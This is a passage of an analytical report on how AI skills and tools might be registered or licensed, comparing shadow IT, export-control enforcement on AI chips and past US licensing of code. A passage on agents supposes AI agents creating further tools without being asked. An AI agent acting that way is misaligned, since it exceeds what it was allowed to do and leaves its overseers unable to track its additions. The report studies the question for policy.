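Judging by the list of causes, faster approval might reduce the use of unreported tools. Respondents to the Stratecast survey complained of slow procedures, which a company can speed up. But none of this research compares similar departments before and after approval became faster. Improving the official tools may not be enough either. In a laboratory experiment by Haag and other colleagues, which the review cites, people who used a shadow system found the official one just as useful as people who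 didn't use one did.

Employees at the Dutch firm could already submit software for approval through an online service desk, which checked its licence, supplier and compliance before it became official. They rarely did. One manager explained that he did not know who the IT department was, and that asking risked a refusal when he needed the tool for a client, a risk that a faster desk would not remove.

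If licensing means that people can disclose a tool only by asking permission to use it, those with useful tools have a reason not to report them. Registration that only records a tool removes the risk of refusal, provided people believe nobody will use the entry to take the tool away.

Letting departments own their tools openly comes closest to such a register. Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden (2017) studied companies that divided the tasks between the IT department and the tool's users, so that hidden systems became controlled ones. Klotz and colleagues describe arrangements in which the IT department might run the platform and check security while the users decide what the tool should do. At the freight company, IT would manage the assistant and its logs, and the clerk would remain responsible for the customs page.

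Organisations don't always remove the shadow systems they discover. *Leaving the Shadow* examines 27 such systems through 35 interviews with people in different industries. Some organisations shut the system down or replaced it, while others kept it under either the IT department or the business unit that had built it. The study explains how organisations reach these outcomes, but because it covers only systems that had already been found, it can't show whether employees are more willing to report a tool when they might be able to keep it.

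### AI that employees hide

The largest academic survey of hidden AI use is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The University of Melbourne team designed and ran it with funding from the university and KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. The survey began in November 2024 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

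Among these workers, 58% used AI at work at least every few months. Of these users, 70% relied on free public tools and 42% had tools from their employer. Of the employees who used AI, 61% had avoided revealing it and 55% had presented AI-generated content as their own. Gillespie and colleagues summarise the two behaviours in an overall figure of 57%. All three percentages include people who answered "rarely", and only 42% had avoided revealing their use "sometimes" or more often.

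Hiding AI use is different from using unapproved AI. An employee might hide from a colleague that an approved assistant wrote a first draft, while another might openly use a banned tool in front of a manager who doesn't mind. The more relevant results for unapproved use are that 44% had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and that 56% had used it without knowing whether they were allowed to, which would have made it hard for them to report a breach.

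Gillespie and colleagues also compared workplaces with different rules:

| Employer's position on generative AI, as employees describe it | Share reporting breaches such as uploading sensitive data |
|---|---|
| Ban | 67% |
| Policy that guides its use | 56% |
| Employee doesn't know | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

The comparison suggests that outright bans may be ineffective, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies may introduce bans after discovering breaches, and companies without a policy have fewer rules to break. The percentages also cover only employees who use AI, so they leave out anyone who obeyed a ban by not using it.

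Leaving those people out could reverse the conclusion. Suppose 60 of 100 employees use AI at a company without a policy, and 20 of 100 do at a company with a ban. At the survey's rates, about 20 people would break rules at the first company and about 13 at the second, even though the breach rate among users is twice as high at the second. Bans seem to stop some people. Of the 27% of workers who never used AI, 14% (about 4% of all workers) gave as a reason that it was not approved or allowed.

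Employees with some AI training were more likely to report inappropriate or complacent use than those without (63% against 46%), and a difference remained after Gillespie and colleagues accounted for how often people used AI. The trained group also checked AI output more carefully. Training may give people more confidence to use AI where they shouldn't.

Interviews show why some people ignore a ban. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, for whom AI can replace a slow series of keystrokes during a meeting. Eight worked at companies that prohibited generative AI, and some of them admitted using it anyway. One participant with supervisory duties had knowingly overlooked colleagues' use when the work improved. These participants had an unusually strong need for AI, but in any workplace, a supervisor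 who benefits from a tool has little reason to report it.

The more recent figures are less reliable. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reports that 66% of office workers secretly use banned AI tools. The article is tagged PagerDuty, a company that sells software for managing IT operations and may benefit when IT managers worry about such use. In the same week, Hale (2026), in *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools*, also put unapproved use at two thirds. The agreement means little, because an unapproved tool is not necessarily banned, and a company may never have considered most of the tools its employees use.

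Evidence of harm also comes from interested parties. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 report by IBM, which sells security services, in which one in five organisations that had a data breach said shadow AI was involved. Breaches cost organisations with a lot of shadow AI an average of $670,000 more. IBM studied only organisations with breaches, so its report can't show how often shadow AI leads to a breach.

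### Does a skill leave the same traces?

A new cloud service leaves signs that a company can look for without the employee's help: an account, often a bill, and network traffic to an unfamiliar address. A skill added to an AI assistant may leave none of these, because the assistant still sends its requests to the same provider and the monthly invoice looks normal. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, lists AI features inside companies' existing software as one reason organisations lose track of AI use.

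| What the employee adds | Traces it leaves | Who could find them |
|---|---|---|
| Macro in a spreadsheet | A file | Anyone who opens the file and looks |
| Unapproved cloud service | An account, perhaps a bill, new network traffic | The IT and finance departments |
| Tool wrapper | An entry in a settings file, a running program, often a login at another service | The IT department, or the other service's operator |
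| Skill in an approved assistant | A text file, and a log entry if the harness records one | Whoever runs the harness |
| Instructions pasted into a personal chatbot account | The conversation | The employee and the chatbot's provider |

Wrappers are easier to find than skills. Canale and Soulis explain that common AI applications list their connected tools in settings files at known places in the user's profile, so a scan can find a wrapper even when it isn't running. But some applications also read settings from individual project folders, which the scan may miss. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor that examined nearly 10,000 developers' computing environments. The vendor found that half the developers had installed at least one wrapper that follows the Model Context Protocol, and that some wrappers were missing from the company's central inventory. The same vendor says security teams see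 about a third of their organisation's AI. It based that estimate on customers of its own discovery product, and it earns more if companies believe they are missing a lot.

A skill is easier to track than a macro in one respect, because the harness can record each skill that the model opens. The freight company could learn from this log that the assistant opened the hiring skill on 14 March and used it for 50 applications. Keeping the log would cost almost nothing, and the manager would not have to remember to report anything. Companies that wanted to know about their spreadsheets had to search for the files and work out what each one did.

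But the log covers only a harness that the company controls. Most AI users in the Melbourne survey had used free public tools, and an employer can't read the logs of an employee's personal account. If the company makes it too difficult to add skills to the official assistant, employees can paste the same instructions into a chatbot on their phones. The official log would then show fewer skills, and the company would know less about which ones employees use.

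Agents may also produce more unreported tools than people did, because they can write scripts and connect wrappers themselves. Canale and Soulis model this as follows:

X(t + 1) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(t) + ρ × A(t)

Here X(t) is the number of unapproved tools in month t, and δ is the share that the organisation removes or abandons each month. A(t) is the number of employees with unapproved agents, each of whom adds ρ tools a month. A share φ of the tools are themselves agents, and each of these creates σ more tools a month without being asked. If σφ is greater than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially. In the illustration, ρ is 0.5 and σφ is 0.10. The number keeps growing if 5% of tools disappear each month, but if 15% disappear it settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10), or ten tools for each employee with unapproved agents.

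Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the model is useful mainly for identifying what to measure. They know of no measurement of σ, and a real company would run out of useful tasks long before exponential growth went very far. The SkillsBench experiment also casts doubt on the model, because agents did worse with skills that other agents had written. An organisation could accumulate many such files without its systems becoming more capable, and the files would burden a register of additions more than they would endanger anyone.

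The causes of shadow IT apply well to skills. A page of instructions is easier to write than a database, it fits the job better than a standard product, and asking for permission still risks a refusal. The prevalence figures don't apply, because they count people and applications rather than skills. Discovery methods that start from bills or installed programs don't apply either. Some motives for secrecy also differ, since an employee may hide AI use to get credit for the work, but a company has no such reason to hide a skill from a regulator.

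The largest gap in the analogy is that shadow IT research concerns what employees don't tell their employers, not what employers leave out of a registry. If the personnel manager's director approves the hiring skill and the IT department installs it, the skill is no longer shadow IT, but the EU's database still has no entry for it. An employer usually wants to find unapproved tools, since it bears the cost of a data leak. But the freight company may prefer not to look, because once it knows about the hiring skill, it can no longer plead ignorance of a provider's duties. A regulator could ask for the harness's logs, but it would need a reason to ask this particular company.

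## How well have export controls on dual-use goods been enforced?

Evading export controls can be a crime, so the officials who enforce them have powers that an employer looking for unapproved software lacks. The controls cover dual-use goods, such as radars and advanced chips, which have both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of these goods and investigates violations.

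### How the controls work

A manufacturer that wants to ship servers with advanced AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia must first find out whether the servers are on the control list, which defines goods by technical properties such as a chip's processing power. If it is unsure, it can ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handled 3,700 such requests in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025).

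Whether listed goods need a licence depends on their destination. Advanced chips for Malaysia have needed one since 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

BIS sends licence applications to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and each recommends whether to approve them. Any disagreement goes to a committee of the departments. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) reports that BIS approved 85% of nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023.

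BIS also keeps lists of buyers. The main one, the Entity List, restricts what people and organisations can buy if BIS reasonably believes they threaten American security or foreign policy. BIS added 465 names in 2023.

Some unlisted goods need a licence too, under catch-all rules. For example, an ordinary pump needs one if the exporter knows it is going to a chemical weapons plant. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an exporter gains little by ignoring obvious signs.

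BIS can also send an officer to visit the buyer, either before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. These visits are called end-use checks. After delivery, the officer checks that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as promised.

| Part of export control | What officials need to know | Closest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | The product's technical properties | A threshold for training computation or capabilities |
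| Licence | The product, the buyer and the intended use | Permission to deploy a model |
| Entity List | Who the buyer is | Removing a developer from the registry |
| Catch-all rule | What the exporter knows about the use | The EU rule on giving a system a high-risk purpose |
| End-use check | What the buyer is doing with the product | Inspecting a deployed agent with its skills and tools |

Rules based on a product's use are better suited than the control list to capabilities added cheaply after deployment, because a product's use can change even if its specification stays the same. The November 2026 rule applies this idea to chips already abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre may need a new licence if it starts supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, even if its owner took no part in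 the original export. The EU's AI Act treats the freight company's hiring skill similarly. In both cases, officials still have to find out that the use has changed.

### Few officers and many shipments

BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. GAO found that more than half of the new positions went to an office that protects communications technology in the United States, which is separate from export controls. The division that reviews licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although applications had grown by 53% by 2023. Enforcement positions rose from 171 to 247, and BIS made 1,509 end-use checks in 2023, up from 1,033 ten years earlier.

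The United States had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, according to congress.wiki (2025), which summarises a bill that would post at least 20. Staff whose main job is to promote American exports do some of the checks. In a study of firearms exports, GAO pointed out that an official might introduce an American company to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor.

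The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS approved post-delivery checks on 642 of about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, or about one in 14,600. If BIS had chosen exports at random, someone who diverted 1,000 shipments would have had about a 7% chance of having even one checked.

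That comparison is somewhat unfair to BIS, because the total includes goods that nobody needs to inspect and BIS tries to pick risky shipments. But BIS didn't complete all of the few checks it had approved. The auditors found 99 still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the software doesn't flag overdue checks and staff have to look up each case individually.

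The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined how BIS chose and followed up checks related to Russia and Belarus. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand, and most of those interviewed didn't know about or use the official criteria for picking risky shipments. One specialist looked back 12 months and another as far as five years. Auditors had also criticised inconsistent selection in 2020.

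In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS made 676 of these checks. It rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable. Officers couldn't complete the other 94, sometimes because they couldn't find the company or it wouldn't cooperate. Staff were supposed to put the buyers in those 94 cases on a watch list within days, so that any future licence application would get more scrutiny. They took more than a year in 23 cases and never did it in 15.

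Prosecution is even slower, with a case generally taking four to five years. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus in those two years and had closed seven by the time of the audit, too few for the auditors to judge its performance. They also concluded that BIS has no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

An AI regulator would probably face the same choice between checking a few systems properly and checking many badly. The export record suggests that it should decide early who will follow up failed checks, since BIS often lost the benefit of inspections it had already carried out.

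### American technology in Russia's war

In February 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States imposed strict controls on dual-use exports to Russia and Belarus. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denies applications to send high-risk goods there as a matter of policy. Two years later, Senator Richard Blumenthal, chair of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, wrote to the commerce secretary about American technology in Russian weapons. His letter cited reporting that Russia still received such technology through other countries (Blumenthal, 2024). The reporting examined chip exports to places including Armenia, Kazakhstan and Turkey.

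The subcommittee's staff then published two reports. In passages of the first quoted by Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, the staff called chipmakers' efforts to improve compliance "abjectly lacking" and said some companies made only cursory checks on their customers. The second, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), concluded that BIS lacked the resources to enforce the controls and relied too much on chipmakers to comply voluntarily, as Fortune (2024) reported. Democrats on the staff wrote both reports while a Democrat was president, so party politics probably doesn't explain the criticism.

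BIS told the auditors that it had added more than 815 entities in Russia, Belarus and other countries to the Entity List. It said it had also worked with the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom to list the goods Russia most wanted for weapons, and that this list had grown from 38 items to 50. The auditors didn't verify these accounts.

American parts in Russian weapons prove that some goods got through, but they don't show how many more Russia would have bought without the controls, or at what price. AI chips are a better case for that question because researchers have tried to estimate the totals.

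### Chips designed to fit the limits

In October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to China. The main limit covered chips that met two conditions. The chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

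Nvidia's A100 met both criteria for needing an export licence. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but needed no licence because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

The department responded a year later by dropping the data-exchange test, so slowing a chip's data exchange no longer exempted it from the controls. It also added a measure of density, the processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370 for processing power, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density.

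According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the department began requiring a licence for them too in April 2025. The department lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip.

The first redesign, the A800, lost little that mattered to many buyers. The second rule forced Nvidia to sell a much weaker chip for training, the H20, which had only about 15% of the processing power of Nvidia's H100. The H20's disadvantage was smaller for running models that were already trained, because it could read from its memory faster than the H100.

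A developer could likewise keep a model just below a threshold for training computation and make up some of the difference with skills and tools. Nvidia had to design a new chip each time the department moved the limit, and its customers can't upgrade an H20 to an H100 themselves, but a user can add a skill to a model by writing a page of instructions.

### How many restricted chips reached China?

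In 2023, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or perhaps the low thousands, and expected larger operations later (CNAS, 2023). CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

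Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the combined processing power of 660,000 H100 chips, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

Epoch reached this number by combining two calculations. The first starts from indictments and journalists' investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that were diverted or missing. Epoch reduces this total for allegations that may be false and for chips that may never have reached China, then increases it for undetected smuggling. The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The median was about 530,000 for the first calculation and 700,000 for the second.

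The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The grey-market calculation follows CNAS's method and borrows some of its numbers, so it can't independently confirm CNAS's estimate. The other calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch used a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80% for that share, guided partly by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Across that range, the answer changes eightfold.

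The evidence is also concentrated in a few cases. About half of the diverted computing power that Epoch lists comes from one case, involving employees of the server maker Super Micro. US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that they were charged with smuggling at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, but Epoch interprets that figure in the indictment as the value of the servers sold to an intermediary company. Prosecutors say explicitly that $510 million worth reached China, and other passages in the indictment suggest that they believe at least half of the total did. They also accuse the group of using fake equipment to mislead an American inspector, so a favourable end-use check is not always reliable.

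In August, Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees over AI servers exported to China (Dent, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, 2026). In October, American authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Eleven people have been charged in four American cases since November 2025, and two of them have pleaded guilty (Faisal, *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, 2026). In each of the four cases, an American supplier sold the chips legally and someone further down the supply chain diverted them.

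This pattern helps to explain the rule of November 2026, which requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that BIS never enforced and that would have covered some model weights as well as chips.

### Can a leaky control still work?

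Epoch estimates that smuggled chips typically resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case, chips that the manufacturer priced at about $50 million sold for more than $103 million, and in another, chips priced at $180 million sold for more than $230 million. A Chinese company with a fixed budget therefore gets fewer chips than it would in a legal market. These prices come from a handful of cases that journalists uncovered, so the average premium could be quite different.

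The evidence on quantity is harder to interpret. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, points out that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while estimated annual Chinese demand for H20s was 1.8 million. It also cites the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who called chip export controls the biggest barrier to Chinese progress.

By Epoch's median estimate, smuggling in 2025 supplied as much computing power as 480,000 H100s, more than a year of unrestricted H20 sales would have. Those sales would have come to 1.8 million chips, but an H20 has only 15% of the power of an H100, so together they would have matched about 270,000 H100s. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 is 140,000 smuggled chips, far fewer than 1.8 million, but most smuggled chips are much more powerful than H20s.

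Smuggling also seems to rise when controls tighten and fall when they loosen. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally in the three months after the licence requirement for H20s began, and grey-market demand appeared to fall when the United States first lifted it. So when a ban stops legal sales, some buyers turn to smugglers. But Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

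Researchers assess the effect of smuggling on the controls differently. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist argue that smuggling has probably undermined the controls significantly. The Action Fund regards smuggling as rampant but still considers the controls a serious obstacle. These views are compatible, since smuggling can significantly weaken the controls without eliminating their effect. Any estimate of the controls' benefit depends on how many chips China would have bought without them, which nobody can observe.

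Controls also give officials grounds to act before they can prove the whole scheme. In 2023, BIS counted 1,846 enforcement results, including detained shipments, seizures, warning letters and cases that led to charges, about a third more than in 2013. It is less clear whether this deters anyone. CNAS notes that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to penalties. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that investigators began examining Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company suspected of diverting chips, in 2024, and that no charges were public by 1 December 2026. The Commerce Department says it acted properly.

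Export licensing delays honest exporters. Licences for chips going to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to data from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, reported by Transport Topics. The average for all licences in fiscal 2023 was 38 days. Some of the delay in 2025 came from the new administration's temporary suspension of licensing rather than from reviewing applications.

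### Why skills would be harder to control than chips

Officials have advantages with chips that they would not have with skills. Nvidia dominates the market for advanced AI chips, so a regulator can learn a great deal from one company's sales records. Chips are also scarce and expensive, and a smuggler who wants more has to find someone to supply them.

Chips can also be counted. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators could then ask about the other 50,000 or so, although missing chips have not necessarily gone to China. This check would not work for a skill stored as a text file, because copying the file leaves the original in place.

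Partial enforcement is also more useful for chips than for dangerous skills. Officials who stop half of the chips going to a buyer halve the buyer's computing power, but if they stop half of the people trying to share a dangerous skill, the rest can still give it to everyone who wants it.

AI capabilities are also added in larger numbers. BIS struggled with nearly 38,000 licence applications in fiscal 2023, and Li and colleagues recorded almost as many new public skills on a single day.

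## What happened when governments tried to license code and technical text?

Export controls also cover software and technical information, which people can copy as easily as a skill. The United States has tried to license such text several times since the early 1990s, which led to court rulings on how far a government may go.

### Encryption source code

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. In the early 1990s the State Department treated encryption software as a munition because foreign armies and criminals could use it to hide their messages from American intelligence.

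Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The code filled fewer than four printed pages. He later wrote instructions in English that translated the code almost word for word. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the State Department told him that he needed a licence to export any of the three, but later dropped the requirement for the paper.

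"Exporting" included posting the code on a website that foreigners could read. After President Clinton moved these controls to the Commerce Department in 1996, people could export a printed book of encryption code without a licence, but they needed one to export the same code on a disk. Officials could refuse any export they considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants couldn't appeal to a court.

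In May 1999, two of the three appeal judges ruled that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe because it can control a machine. The majority replied that programmers write source code for people to read, and that a computer can't use it until a compiler has translated it. More importantly, they thought that speech doesn't lose its protection because it also has a practical function. They observed that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let officials license what people say. They considered Bernstein's English instructions even "nearer the heartland of the First Amendment" than his code.

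The dissenting judge thought source code was more like a tool. Academics may discuss it, but most people who obtain encryption code never read it and only want to keep their messages secret.

The majority called its ruling narrow. It didn't decide that all software is speech, and it objected to the officials' unlimited discretion and the lack of safeguards as well as to the licence itself. The court withdrew the ruling that September to rehear the case, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, and the government changed the rules before the new hearing.

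The Sixth Circuit's *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000) is therefore the firmer precedent. Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but required a licence for an electronic version if it contained the controlled code. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts consider what the code does only later, when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech and sent the case back to the lower court.

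### From a licence to an email

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) replaced the licence required for most public source code with a notice. The author had to email the government the code's web address or a copy by the time the code went online. Nobody reviewed the code first, and people who later used it didn't have to report anything.

This amounted to a registry of published text. It required very little of authors, and officials couldn't refuse an entry. It also partly avoided the problem of outdated entries. In the form still in force today, an author who sent a copy must send another whenever the encryption functions change, but an author who sent a web address only has to report a new address, because officials can look up the latest version there.

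In 2021 the government stopped requiring most of these notices. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) kept the requirement only for "non-standard" cryptography, which generally means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has published elsewhere. The bureau expected 80% fewer notices about public encryption software. It wanted to reduce the burden on exporters and believed the change still served national security.

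The bureau evidently thought that most of the entries weren't worth collecting. Officials learn little from a notice about a standard method, which they can look up in the published standard, but an unfamiliar method may be new to them. The notices gave officials a list of authors' code but could not slow the spread of encryption, because an author could send one and post the code the same day without waiting for permission. Bernstein argued in an amended complaint in 2002 that even the new rules were a prior restraint, but the case ended without a ruling in his favour on that point.

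### Intrusion software

After the Arab Spring, human rights groups documented how repressive governments had used Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France then persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on export controls, to add such software to its list in 2013 (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

The new entries defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's defences, then takes data or makes the computer follow outside instructions. The countries controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, along with unpublished technology for developing it. They chose not to control the software itself, because anyone with an infected computer could have become an exporter by forwarding an email.

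In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed American rules to put this into effect. The bureau normally issued such rules in final form, but officials feared that these might harm the country's cyber defences, so they asked for comments first. They received more than 260, virtually all negative, according to Kevin Wolf (2016), the Commerce Department official who was responsible for export controls.

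Many of the objections concerned people who protect computers. Security companies test a client's network by attacking it with the client's permission, so their tools must avoid detection and extract data as a criminal's do. They often write new scripts in the middle of a test. Researchers who find a flaw have to explain to the software's maker how someone could exploit it. Many of these researchers are self-taught and live abroad, and the maker may never have heard of them until they report the flaw. A maker that had to wait for a licence before replying would leave its customers exposed for longer.

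*United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* (Hall, 2016) reports that in March 2016 the commerce secretary announced that the United States would not impose the controls for the time being. American negotiators failed to change the international wording that December but succeeded a year later. The revised list covers software designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, rather than all software designed to communicate with it. It exempts technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

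The American rule took effect in January 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The Federal Register (2021) sets out a broad exception that lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without a licence. The exception doesn't cover sanctioned countries or many foreign government buyers. It also doesn't cover an exporter who knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the system owner's permission. The rule doesn't apply to published software and technology.

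Officials started by describing dangerous software and ended with a rule that depends mostly on who receives it and why. This makes sense when attackers and defenders use the same text, but the exporter has to know the customer. Someone who publishes a free security skill usually doesn't know who will download it.

### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The State Department ordered the company to take its files down in 2013, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. The company sued, and the government agreed in a 2018 settlement to let it publish the files. Several states went to court to stop their publication.

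The federal government then moved most of these files from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's. A court order delayed the move until 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register (2021). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), anyone who wants to post a file online for making a gun, or a gun's frame or receiver, first needs a licence from the Commerce Department if the file is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool.

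This is narrower than a ban on information about making guns. A book on gunsmithing doesn't meet the definition, and a drawing that someone must convert before a machine can use it may not either. The machine's file format gives officials a fairly clear boundary, but a reader with the right software can convert such a drawing into a file the machine can use.

New Jersey went further in 2018 by making it a crime to distribute such files to people who aren't licensed gun manufacturers, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The Buckeye Firearms Association's *3rd Circuit* reports that Defense Distributed stopped sharing its files and later resumed with checks on users' locations and licences. Defense Distributed also challenged the law as a violation of free speech.

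The company lost that challenge in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use to express anything. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges accepted that other code can be speech but found that Defense Distributed hadn't presented enough facts to show that its files were. The court refused a rehearing in April.

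In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all communicative code, or only code with further signs of expression. They argue that the appeal courts now disagree. The narrower reading does seem to be in tension with Junger's case, in which the Sixth Circuit protected source code as a category because programmers communicate with it.

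Because of the controls, one well-known publisher now checks who is downloading. They didn't stop other people from improving the designs. *Printing Violence*, a report by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, cites research showing that printed guns have become considerably more sophisticated since 2013. Nobody can observe how many more people would have printed guns if the files had been freely available throughout.

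### The weights of closed AI models

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was mainly about chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. The control covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send them to much of the world, although companies based in the United States and certain allied countries had an exception.

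Model weights are numbers that nobody reads for their ideas, so they are less obviously speech than Bernstein's code. The rule still exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because a foreign buyer could download the open model instead. The threshold for needing a licence would have risen whenever anyone, inside or outside the United States, released a stronger open model.

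In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The formal repeal followed in November 2026. The control on weights was therefore never tested. It wouldn't have applied to skills anyway, because a customer who writes a skill doesn't send the weights anywhere.

### Permission to publish

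| Text | First American control | Position in 2026 | If the author publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption source code | Licence before posting | Notice for non-standard methods only | Exempt, after any required notice |
| Intrusion software tools | Proposed licences with few exceptions | Licence depends mainly on the recipient and the use | Exempt |
| Gun files | Licence before posting | Licence for files ready for a machine | Controlled if posted in that form |
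| Weights of closed models | Licence for many destinations | Repealed | Exempt |

Most technical information can be exported without a licence once it has been published. The reason is partly practical, since it is pointless to stop one company from sending abroad what anyone can download, and partly constitutional, since a licence to publish is the kind of restraint that American courts distrust most. Oddly, this means that a researcher may need a licence to send an unpublished attack tool to one foreign customer, but does not need one to post the same tool for the whole world.

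The exemption isn't automatic. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists gun files and encryption code as exceptions. Congress or the Commerce Department could try to add certain skills to the list, but a court would probably ask how the authorities define those skills, how quickly they decide and whether an author can appeal.

A duty to notify is easier to defend than a licence because it doesn't delay publication. It still carries constitutional risk, since courts also limit the government's power to compel speech. These limits come from American law, and other countries can go further if their constitutions allow it. They would still have to distinguish attackers' text from defenders', a problem the Wassenaar countries worked on for four years.

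### Is a skill more like a book or a gun file?

A skill resembles Bernstein's English instructions more closely than anything else in these cases. It explains a method in ordinary language that a person can read and learn from. A new clerk could use the freight company's customs page without a computer. The Ninth Circuit's 1999 remark about spoken commands also describes skills fairly well.

The government's best reply is the dissenting judge's argument. Someone who installs a hundred skills may not read any of them, and wants them only for what the agent does with them. Under the Third Circuit's test, a script in a skill's folder might get no protection if nobody uses it to communicate. The written instructions would probably be harder to deny protection, because they are in a language that people speak. A court could therefore protect the instructions but not the script in the same folder.

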